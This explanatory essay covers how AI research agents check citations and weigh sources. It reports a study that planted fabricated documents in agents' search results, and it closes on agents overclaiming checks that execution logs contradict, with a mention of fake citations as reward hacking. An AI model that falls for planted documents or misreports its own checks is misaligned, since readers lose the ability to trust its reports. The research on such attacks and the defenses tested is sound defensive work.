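SCORE's teams built three automated systems, which did worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was picking up some kind of signal but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own.

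A later competition produced better machine forecasts. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* describes a contest in which teams gave each claim a probability of replicating. The organizers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

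In the first round, none of the ten teams scored below 0.25. The organizers then released the outcomes for the teams to train on, and in the second round all 15 teams did. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, which is still below the human forecasts in SCORE, although the claims were different. The Center for Open Science wants to see scores consistently below 0.20 before relying on such forecasts. A system would score about 0.20 if it gave half the claims a 72% chance of replicating and the other half a 28% chance, and was right about both rates. Even then, more than a quarter of the claims it favored would fail to replicate.

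A forecast also can't replace a test, because it depends on what the authors wrote. If they had invented the data but described a large and careful experiment, a forecaster might well give the claim a high score. An agent can use a forecast as the prior probability, p, to decide which claims to check further. Suppose a search for existing replications has a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, and an uncaught error costs $50. By the earlier rule, the search is worth up to $7 for a claim with a forecast of 30%, but only $2 for one with a forecast of 80%.

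## Checking citations and weighing what sources say

When an agent can't rerun or replicate a study, it can still cite the study and report its findings. Suppose an agent writes that a new bus lane cut journey times by 12%, and cites a page on the city's website. The agent can check fairly well whether the page exists and gives that figure by opening it and looking for the number. But finding the number only shows that the city published it, not that it is right. Unless the agent can get the journey data, it has to judge the figure indirectly, from who else reports it, how they know, and what they stand to gain.

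### From the address to the passage

*Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026) describes a set of instructions for an AI agent that checks the references in a manuscript. The agent matches the citations with the reference list, then looks up each reference in databases such as Crossref and PubMed to confirm the title, authors, journal and date. Finally, it tries to find the full text and reads the relevant passages to see whether they support the sentence that cites them. In one of Turner's drafts, the agent caught a citation to a 2009 article by Quentin Vicens and Phil Bourne about combining teaching and research, when Turner had meant to cite their 2007 article about successful collaboration. Checking only whether the reference existed would have missed this error.

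To check a cited web page, the agent first requests its address. The request can fail because the address was invented, because the page has been removed, or because the site blocks automated programs, as many do. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, look up dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed, and the agent may be able to read it there. If not, they count the address as invented, which will sometimes be wrong because the archive hasn't saved every page. Their tool couldn't classify some addresses, and when they tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked. An agent should therefore report a page it couldn't open as unchecked. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, instructs its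 checking model not to treat a failed download as a contradiction.

Next, the agent has to find the relevant passage. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a model receives one claim and the full text of the cited paper, and must return the strongest passage with its page number. It must give the closest passage even if it decides that the paper doesn't support the claim. Having the passage makes the verdict easier to audit, because a text search can confirm that it is in the paper. For a direct quotation, that search is most of the check, but the agent should also read the surrounding lines in case the speaker was describing someone else's view.

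The last step is to check whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. "Journey times fell by 12% in the morning rush hour" doesn't entail that they fell by 12% overall. A text search can't detect the difference, so this step usually relies on a language model's judgment, the weakest tier in Ding and colleagues' ranking. Judging entailment is still easier than deciding from memory whether the claim is true, and a reader with the passage can repeat the check. The model should see the passage and not just the citation, because *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that adding any citation, real or fabricated, increased hallucination on average across seven models.

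### How often citations fail

Rao and colleagues tested the web addresses that ten AI systems, mostly from 2025, cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% also had no archived copy, which suggests they were invented. Google's deep research agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

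This problem is easy to reduce with a tool that tests web addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool and let them correct their answers. They report that broken links fell below 1% for all three, but they also class 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, so its true rate may be nearer 2%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

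A working link says little about whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. These are the results for five of them, all of which newer models have since overtaken:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
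| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a sentence can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The scoring is also somewhat harsh. A language model judged each citation, and uncertain cases counted as failures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, some of which the agent may not have meant it to cover.

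The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 78.6% with a limit of two tool calls to 45.9% with a limit of ten and 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from different pages, though longer research may also lead to more detailed claims that are harder to support.

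*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for mixing. It examines three open-source research systems in which several agents pass information to one another, and compares each agent's sentences with the material that agent received. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarized all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as unsupported statements. They were labeled automatically, and the labels matched human ones only 76% of the time.

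The agent that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced 84.7% of the errors in them. Hirsch and colleagues told that agent not to use uncited information, and gave it excerpts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall, the share of claims that the cited sources support, rose by 5%. It seems sensible for an agent to check its final sentences against the original pages, because its notes may contain errors.

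The reported rate of bad citations also depends on how researchers count partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three Chinese models made to real papers and trial records. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong source in 15.9%. *InsightRAG* counts partial support as support, which would give a success rate of 84% here instead of 37%. A second judge model classified 10.6% of the sources as wrong, so the two judges' labels differed in many cases.

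### Whether models still invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early study by Walters and Wilder, who asked two models for short literature reviews. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Models have improved since then, but not uniformly. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested models without web search. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate but answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of its answers contained a fabricated reference. These rates are per response rather than per reference, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

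*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), from November, states that newer models fabricate citations less often but still do it, and Turner wrote in December that models invent references much less than they used to. Giving a model real records to choose from helps a great deal. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), no model given such records invented more than 1.2% of its citations in the first round. For agents that search, unsupported claims now seem to be a bigger problem than invented sources.

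A model that fabricates a smaller share of its references can still produce more fake ones if it cites more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared newer and older models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families. The newer models cited so much more that the number of fabricated references per response rose in every comparison. The paper suggests, but didn't test, that training with search tools may have taught the models to cite sources, and that they keep doing so when they can't search.

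Fake references have also become more common in published papers, presumably because more authors use AI. 林 (2026) interviews Maxim Topaz, who led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. The audit found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz began the project after an AI tool added a fake reference to a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed it when checking the references, but a journal editor noticed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that many papers contain a few fake references each, so an agent can't avoid them by excluding a few bad papers.

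Fake references are still rare enough for false alarms to be a problem. Topaz's team had to check more than 97 million references, or about 39 per paper. At the 2026 rate, roughly one reference in 6,800 is fake. If a checker wrongly flagged one real reference in 1,000, it would raise about seven false alarms for every fake. An agent should therefore look in a second database before it calls a reference invented.

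### When several sources agree

Once an agent knows what a source says, it can look for other sources that agree. Suppose a source reports a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. Each independent report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the odds start even, one report makes them 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Five independent reports make them 3⁵, or 243, to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

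If the other four sources copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false. Each copy multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 75%.

Most real cases fall in between. Let c be the probability that a later source copies the first one instead of investigating for itself. Each later report then multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.3(1 − c))

| Chance that each later source copies | Effect of each later report on the odds | Probability after five reports |
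|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 3 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | × 1.46 | 93% |
| 0.9 | × 1.06 | 79% |
| 1 | × 1 | 75% |

Goldman's general rule in *Experts* (2001) is that once you know one person believes a claim, a second person's agreement is further evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who believe everything a guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief. Nor does a follower who accepts only 80% of what the guru says, if that follower is as likely to accept the false statements as the true ones.

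A source can add evidence even if another source influenced it. Goldman describes someone who listens to an expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert missed, and agrees only after answering them. Similarly, a newspaper adds evidence when it hears of a story from a rival but confirms it with its own interviews.

Sources that don't report a claim also affect the odds that it is true, but a search for the claim tends to miss them. With the same figures, a source fails to report a true claim 10% of the time and a false one 70% of the time, so each missing report divides the odds by 7. If eight independent sources looked into a claim and only five reported it, the odds are 243 to 343, a probability of 41%. An agent that found only the five reports would put the probability at 99.6%. A missing report matters only if the source would have been likely to cover the claim, such as a transport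 magazine that reviews every new bus lane.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

An agent can count its independent sources by following each page's links and attributions back to the earliest source and comparing dates and wording. Suppose it finds five articles about the bus lane. Three link to a press release from the city, and a fourth repeats a sentence from the press release without naming it. The fifth describes a university team that timed the buses with its own sensors. That makes two independent sources, so the odds are 9 to 1, or 90%.

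Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying. Two accurate articles will both give the figure as 12% whether or not one copied the other. But if both misspell the street's name in the same way, they probably have a common source.

Tracing fails when writers don't reveal their sources. Two journalists may have spoken to the same anonymous official, or someone may have used AI to rewrite a press release so thoroughly that no sentence matches. Using several AI agents doesn't guarantee independence either. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* reports evidence that different models tend to cite the same work. If an agent can't tell whether reports are independent, it should assume some copying, as in the middle rows of the table.

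Some citations refer to documents that don't exist. aarontay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it creates a record from the bibliographies that mention it. A fabricated reference can then accumulate citations and look like an established work. An agent should count such a record as a source only if it can find the document.

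### Choosing between experts

Sources often disagree, and then counting them may not help, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent. Goldman, responding to Hardwig's description of trust in experts as blind, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts:

| Evidence | What an agent can find by searching | Why it may mislead a novice |
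|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Papers, replies and debates | A skilled debater can seem more expert |
| Agreement from other experts | Surveys, reviews and citation counts | The others may be copying or conforming |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Degrees, jobs and prizes | Both sides may have impressive ones |
| Interests and biases | Funding statements and employers | Each side may accuse the other |
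| Track record | Past predictions and their outcomes | The sides may dispute what counts as success |

An agent can find some evidence of every kind by searching, and interests are often among the easiest to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Because almost all the company-sponsored reports are favorable, a favorable conclusion in one of them means little, unless companies mostly sponsored research on the better drugs.

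Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice today can't work out whether a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 is right, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who gets many such predictions right probably has real expertise, and a novice can recognize that expertise without sharing it. But track records are often unavailable, and they take an agent more work than the other four kinds of evidence because it has to find old predictions and score them.

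Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these are the right kinds of evidence but argues that a novice would already need expertise to use them well. Agreement among scientists is one example. All scientists rely heavily on one another, and how much they should varies by field, so if critics of climate science call its consensus groupthink, an outsider can't easily judge whether the researchers defer to one another too much. Levy thinks that people mostly use such evidence to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its professors. People who start by trusting the wrong institutions can apply the same criteria just as carefully and end up trusting the wrong experts.

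This is a serious problem for long-running public disputes, where one side may work hard to imitate the signs of expertise. Levy remarks that if a track record could easily settle such a dispute, it would usually have done so already. But many of the questions research agents get aren't disputes of this kind. Perhaps nobody has compared two economists' old inflation forecasts with what happened. An agent could do so in a few minutes without being an economist, though it would have to trust the official inflation figures. Even inconclusive evidence is useful if it favors the right expert more often than the wrong one. If both sides have equally good credentials, the agent shouldn't change its mind because of them, and it may do best to report the disagreement.

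Levy's point about starting with the right trust still applies. An agent gets its initial sense of which institutions are reliable from its training, and it can't check that sense from a neutral position.

### Misleading documents in search results

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tests what happens when a research agent comes across a convincing but false document. The researchers took 100 research tasks and had a model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, invent a false conclusion for each and write documents supporting it. One set of documents described a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program, citing accuracy figures and praise from a scientific journal. The researchers confirmed that every conclusion was false and kept only the documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, which left 5,933.

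They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, without publishing them online. They ran each system with three different models and counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

Without the documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% did. Adding more made little difference, as 61.0% did with three documents and 58.3% with five. The main problem was therefore that the agents gave far too much weight to a single document, not that they saw the claim repeated. All three models in the research systems were also among the five judges, so each had correctly rejected every document when the researchers asked it to check. During a long research task, they often didn't make that check or didn't act on it.

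The failure rate hardly depended on where the documents ranked in the search results, but it rose from 40.5% when they appeared in the first search to 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report, with no further research to do. Documents in the style of a scientific paper misled the agents 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the documents to obscure institutions instead of prestigious ones lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. The agents seem to have relied on credentials, which a forger can easily invent.

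Google's Gemini Deep Research had the same weakness. The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as files and left web search on. Gemini reached the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, but in only 8% when the documents were attributed to low-authority institutions. These rates don't measure how often agents reach false conclusions in normal use, because the researchers wrote each document to fit the agent's question.

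Zhu and colleagues tried two defenses on DeerFlow. In the first, they prompted the agent to treat what it found as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. In the second, the same model reviewed the finished report, searched for evidence on each important claim, and corrected, qualified or removed the claims that failed this check.

| Defense | Reports reaching the false conclusion, range across three models |
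|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt before the research | 37–57% |
| Review after the research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both defenses worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate with both was 62%, slightly higher than with either alone. The reviewing agent searched the same altered results as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation. To check a claim about a chemistry program, the agent would do better to consult the developer's manual directly, since a forger is much less likely to control it. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence when it enters the agent's notes and again when the agent writes the report.

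An agent can also search a collection that people have already vetted. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models predicted which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had given each claim. The researchers scored them by macro F1, which weights all six ratings equally and has a maximum of 1. Models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models but not others. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a curated database, the best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without them.

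However, the database consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, so it often contained the answer the models were supposed to predict. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can use an existing, reliable fact-check, but much weaker evidence that curated sources would help with a new claim, for which the chatbot would have to weigh the evidence itself.

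## Claims that the agent's tools cannot settle

An agent can't settle some claims, however well it searches and weighs its sources. In the earlier drug report, for example, the manufacturer says it warned doctors about side effects. If the company keeps its letters private, the agent can't find them by searching, though a court could order the company to hand them over. The reason an agent can't check a claim largely determines what it can still do and who could settle the matter.

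| Why the claim resists checking | Example | Best partial check | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone withholds access | The company warned doctors in March | Look for doctors or regulators who published the letter | A court or regulator that can demand the files |
| The event left no record | Two founders had the idea for their company on a walk in 2009 | Compare what each founder said over the years | Possibly nobody |
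| The outcome lies in the future | A company will replace its encryption by June 2027 | Its progress so far and its record on past deadlines | Anyone, after the date |
| It concerns intentions or inner states | A minister resigned on principle | Earlier statements, and what the minister stood to gain | The minister, if honest and self-aware |
| It says that nothing of a kind exists | No customer has reported a battery fire | Search where a report would probably appear | Anyone with one example can refute it; confirming it takes a complete list |
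| It concerns what would have happened otherwise | Without the bus lane, journeys would have got slower | Compare similar streets that have no bus lane | Nobody, for a single street |
| It is a value judgment | The bus lane was worth the money | Check the costs and time savings it relies on | Nobody, by checking; voters or officials can decide |

A claim can have several of these problems at once. To confirm that the drug company delayed its warning to protect sales, someone would need both its private files and evidence of what its managers were thinking.

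Inner states are hard to check even for people with full access. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* notes that people can insure against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged tomorrow, because a court can establish only whether it rained. The post suggests that people treat information as verifiable when many sources would confidently give the same answer. But a totalitarian regime can make everyone agree that it is fair, and even that its fairness is a verifiable fact. By Goldman's rule, that agreement is worthless as evidence, because people would say the same thing if the regime were unfair.

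An unsuccessful search is good evidence that something doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that no battery fire has been reported. If its search would find an existing report 80% of the time, finding nothing raises that probability to 83%. If the search would find one only 10% of the time, the probability rises to just 53%. Mathematics is an exception because a proof can rule out every possible example, as OpenAI's proof did for algorithms that beat an exponent of 9/4.

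When there are many similar cases, researchers can estimate what would have happened otherwise. A city could randomly choose which of 40 streets get bus lanes and compare average journey times between the two groups. That would be good evidence about the typical effect of a bus lane, but nobody can observe the same street in the same month both with and without one.

### What nobody can check and what this agent can't check today

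An agent that can't check a claim should ask what would have to change for a check to succeed. It might need a journal subscription, another hour, or a court order, or it might have to wait until June 2027. In all these cases someone could check the claim, even if this agent can't today. But if the claim is about what two founders discussed on a walk, and both died without telling anyone, probably nothing would help.

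An agent can easily decide too soon that it must take a claim on trust. For example, the origin of the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves seemed to depend on one man's memory until Claude found the clock readings that regenerate them. Saying that a claim can't be checked implies that no way to check it exists, and an agent can usually justify saying only that the tools and sources it tried didn't settle the matter.

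### Unverifiable claims can be true

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory alone. It started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects linked there, and kept following the links in each new article. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, took up to ten atomic claims from each article in a sample and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject.

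| Links away from Vannevar Bush | Articles checked | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The number of links is a rough measure of obscurity. Wikipedia had articles on all ten sampled subjects one link away, but on only 51% of those six links away. The percentages for claims cover only subjects that have an article. The top row is imprecise because it comes from just ten articles.

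An agent that treated every unsupported claim as false would conclude that 44% of the claims six links away were wrong, although Wikipedia contradicted only 1%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods as its subjects become more obscure. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the share of true claims six links away could be anywhere from 56% to 99%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are true.

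The refuted share probably also misses most of the claims the model makes up. If the model invents an award for an obscure chemist, the chemist's Wikipedia article just won't mention the award, so the claim will count as unverifiable rather than refuted. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper about the project's website, acknowledges that the unverifiable claims may be either little-known facts or plausible hallucinations.

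Some of these claims are easy to check with another source. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims in an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six open, and a set of vetted websites supported five of those six. But that example is unusually favorable. In a random sample, the vetted websites alone left 42.8% of claims unverifiable, compared with 30.5% for Wikipedia, though they had evidence on more of the subjects.

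### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on their websites saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses. They didn't name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

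Anthropic had released much more about an earlier discovery. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. According to Cryptography Engineering (2026), the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code can run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is only a speedup, so checking it takes experts or a formal proof of a carefully worded theorem. Outsiders have no code or theorem for checking the December weaknesses.

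They do have statements from governments. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. These messages are compatible because military secrets may have to stay safe for decades.

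Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. It was therefore unclear whether the NSA's warning was about that attack or something else.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) clarified this on December 3. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists there had been a new and valid discovery concerning other algorithms, which are in use now. Whitehouse works for neither AI company nor the US government, so his statement makes it less likely that the companies invented or badly exaggerated their findings.

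But Whitehouse also said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he declined to name the algorithms. Martin doesn't report whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. If they did, "valid" is strong evidence, because they would probably have noticed a serious mistake. If the NCSC relied on the American assessment, its confirmation adds very little. Using the earlier figures for sources that may copy, even a 50% chance of copying means a report multiplies the odds by about 1.5 instead of 3.

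The confirmation may also cover less than the joint statement. Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery" and left it to the NSA to say who had made it, while the companies describe weaknesses that each found separately. The link to Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their own statement, in which they identify their findings as the ones the US government had mentioned.

The companies gain a reputation for powerful models, and the NCSC wants organizations to take its deadlines for post-quantum encryption seriously. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the deadlines aren't optional. But the NCSC didn't bring them forward, which is consistent with its view that there is no immediate threat. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, so the statements aren't fully independent. The fall in Bitcoin's price that week isn't separate evidence of a weakness either, because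 traders were reacting to the same warnings.

An agent can check some of what the companies do next. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An agent can connect to a company's public servers and see whether they offer post-quantum encryption. An expensive early migration would suggest that the companies believe what they announced, but they could still be wrong about the mathematics.

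### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that, under the equations of fluid flow, a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. A computer has checked the proof, and anyone with the files can repeat the check and read the theorem's statement.

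The dispute is about where the method came from. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who announced the Jacobian counterexample. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the two did this work partly with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and say their work may have influenced the result without attribution.

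Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any ties to other research. According to Live Science, the company also denies having seen the pair's work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Washenko (2026) calls the credit "murky". Both sides have something to gain, since mathematicians care about priority and Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI.

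The proof would pass a computer check whether OpenAI had found the method independently or copied it, so the check is no evidence either way. An agent can get further by splitting the dispute into parts:

- Whether anyone at OpenAI had heard of the method depends partly on private messages. A remark over lunch might have left no record at all.
- Whether the Codex prompts reached the model depends on how OpenAI stores and uses customers' data. The company has records of this, and an outside inspector could examine them.
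- Whether OpenAI's agents would have found the method anyway is a question about what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI could repeat the run with a model that had certainly never seen the work. A success would show that the model didn't need help, but it might still have had help the first time.
- How much credit someone deserves for an idea that another group turns into a proof is a value judgment.

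Comparing the two methods is the best check available to most outsiders, but it is weak. Suppose the methods had a 90% chance of being this similar if OpenAI used the pair's idea, and a 60% chance if it didn't, because both groups started from the same published research. The similarity would then multiply the odds that OpenAI borrowed the idea by only 1.5. The same unusual mistake in both manuscripts would be much better evidence.

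### How a claimant can make a private claim checkable

Someone with a secret has several ways to let outsiders check part of a claim without publishing the secret, so they don't have to take the whole claim on trust.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash now and the content later | The content existed in exactly this form when the hash appeared | Whether the content is true, who wrote it, and whether there were other hashes |
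| Sign a record | Someone with the signing key approved these exact words | Whether the words are true and whether anyone stole the key |
| Publish a zero-knowledge proof | A secret input passes a stated test | Whether the test captures the claim and whether the software works |
| Admit an independent inspector | Nothing by itself; outsiders get a report from someone who saw the evidence | The inspector's skill and honesty, and whether the inspector saw everything |

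A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly work out the file from the code or find another file with the same code. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted the hash of a draft in July and released the draft in September, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the draft existed in July. But the hash wouldn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the draft.

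Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly publish the hash of a document describing the weaknesses, then release the document once the world has switched to safer methods. If the document were short, they would have to include a long random string. Without it, anyone could identify an algorithm named in the document by hashing the few dozen likely names and seeing which one matched. The hash would show only what the companies had written by the date they published the hash, so cryptographers would still have to check the mathematics.

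Hashes can mislead if the claimant chooses which ones to open. Before a tournament with eight teams, a claimant could post eight hashes, each of a prediction naming a different winner, and later reveal only the correct one. An agent should check whether the claimant posted other hashes that remain unopened, although the claimant could have posted them under another name.

A digital signature ties a record to whoever holds a secret key. aneralabs points out that if an AI company signs a model's response, the signature ordinarily proves only that the company signed it. The company might have used a cheaper model than the one it advertised. Publishing a hash of the advertised model doesn't help, because the company could still answer a particular request with another. Signatures also depend on cryptographic algorithms, and until Anthropic and OpenAI name the affected ones, outsiders can't rule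 out that a common signature scheme is among them.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that addresses the problem of substituted models. The provider first commits to a particular model, then produces a cryptographic proof that each response came from it, though the proof does not show whether the response is true. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

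A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a secret passes a test without revealing the secret. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. Anyone can confirm from the proof that the program ran correctly and returned 5, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google used such a proof in March 2026. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that breaking the elliptic curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies would take a much smaller quantum computer than previously thought. To avoid publishing instructions for an attack, Google kept secret its quantum circuits, the sequences of operations such a computer would run. It instead proved that it had a circuit of the stated size that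 correctly performed one step of the attack, adding two points on a curve, for 9,024 pseudorandom inputs (Symbolic Software, 2026). By the rule of three, the circuit's failure rate on such inputs is probably below about 0.03%.

Google's proof doesn't cover Babbush and Neven's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the attack in a few minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about future hardware, which outsiders still have to judge. The software also needs checking. Trail of Bits exploited programming errors to produce a false proof that Google's checker accepted. Google has since fixed the errors, which didn't affect its scientific claims.

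The secrecy became less important after other researchers worked out the hidden circuits themselves. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that they reproduced and improved the circuits within two months. The same could happen with the December weaknesses, since two companies have already found some of them independently.

Until then, a small group of academic cryptographers could study the attacks under a confidentiality agreement and report whether they work. Outsiders would still be relying on testimony, but from people who had read the mathematics and had less to gain. OpenAI's denial would be harder to check. An inspector would have to search months of messages and computer logs for any sign of Buckmaster's method, and finding nothing would support the denial only to the extent that borrowing the method would have left a trace there.

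## Whether agents report their own checks truthfully

A research agent may report that it checked every figure against its source. A reader who sees only the report has to take this on trust. But the evidence usually exists, because the software that runs an agent can keep an execution record, a log of the agent's tool calls and the results it received. An overclaim is a report of work or checking that this record contradicts. If an agent states that it opened all 40 of its sources, but the log shows that it opened 25, it has overclaimed, even if everything it wrote about the other 15 is true.

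When an agent reports checks it didn't run, its real checks become less useful to the reader. The check described earlier passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so if 70% of claims are true to begin with, a claim that passes has a 96% chance of being true. If the agent runs the check on only half the claims and marks the unchecked half "verified" too, it will mark 97.5% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones that way. A claim marked "verified" then has only an 81% chance of being true.

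### Reviews of files the agent never opened

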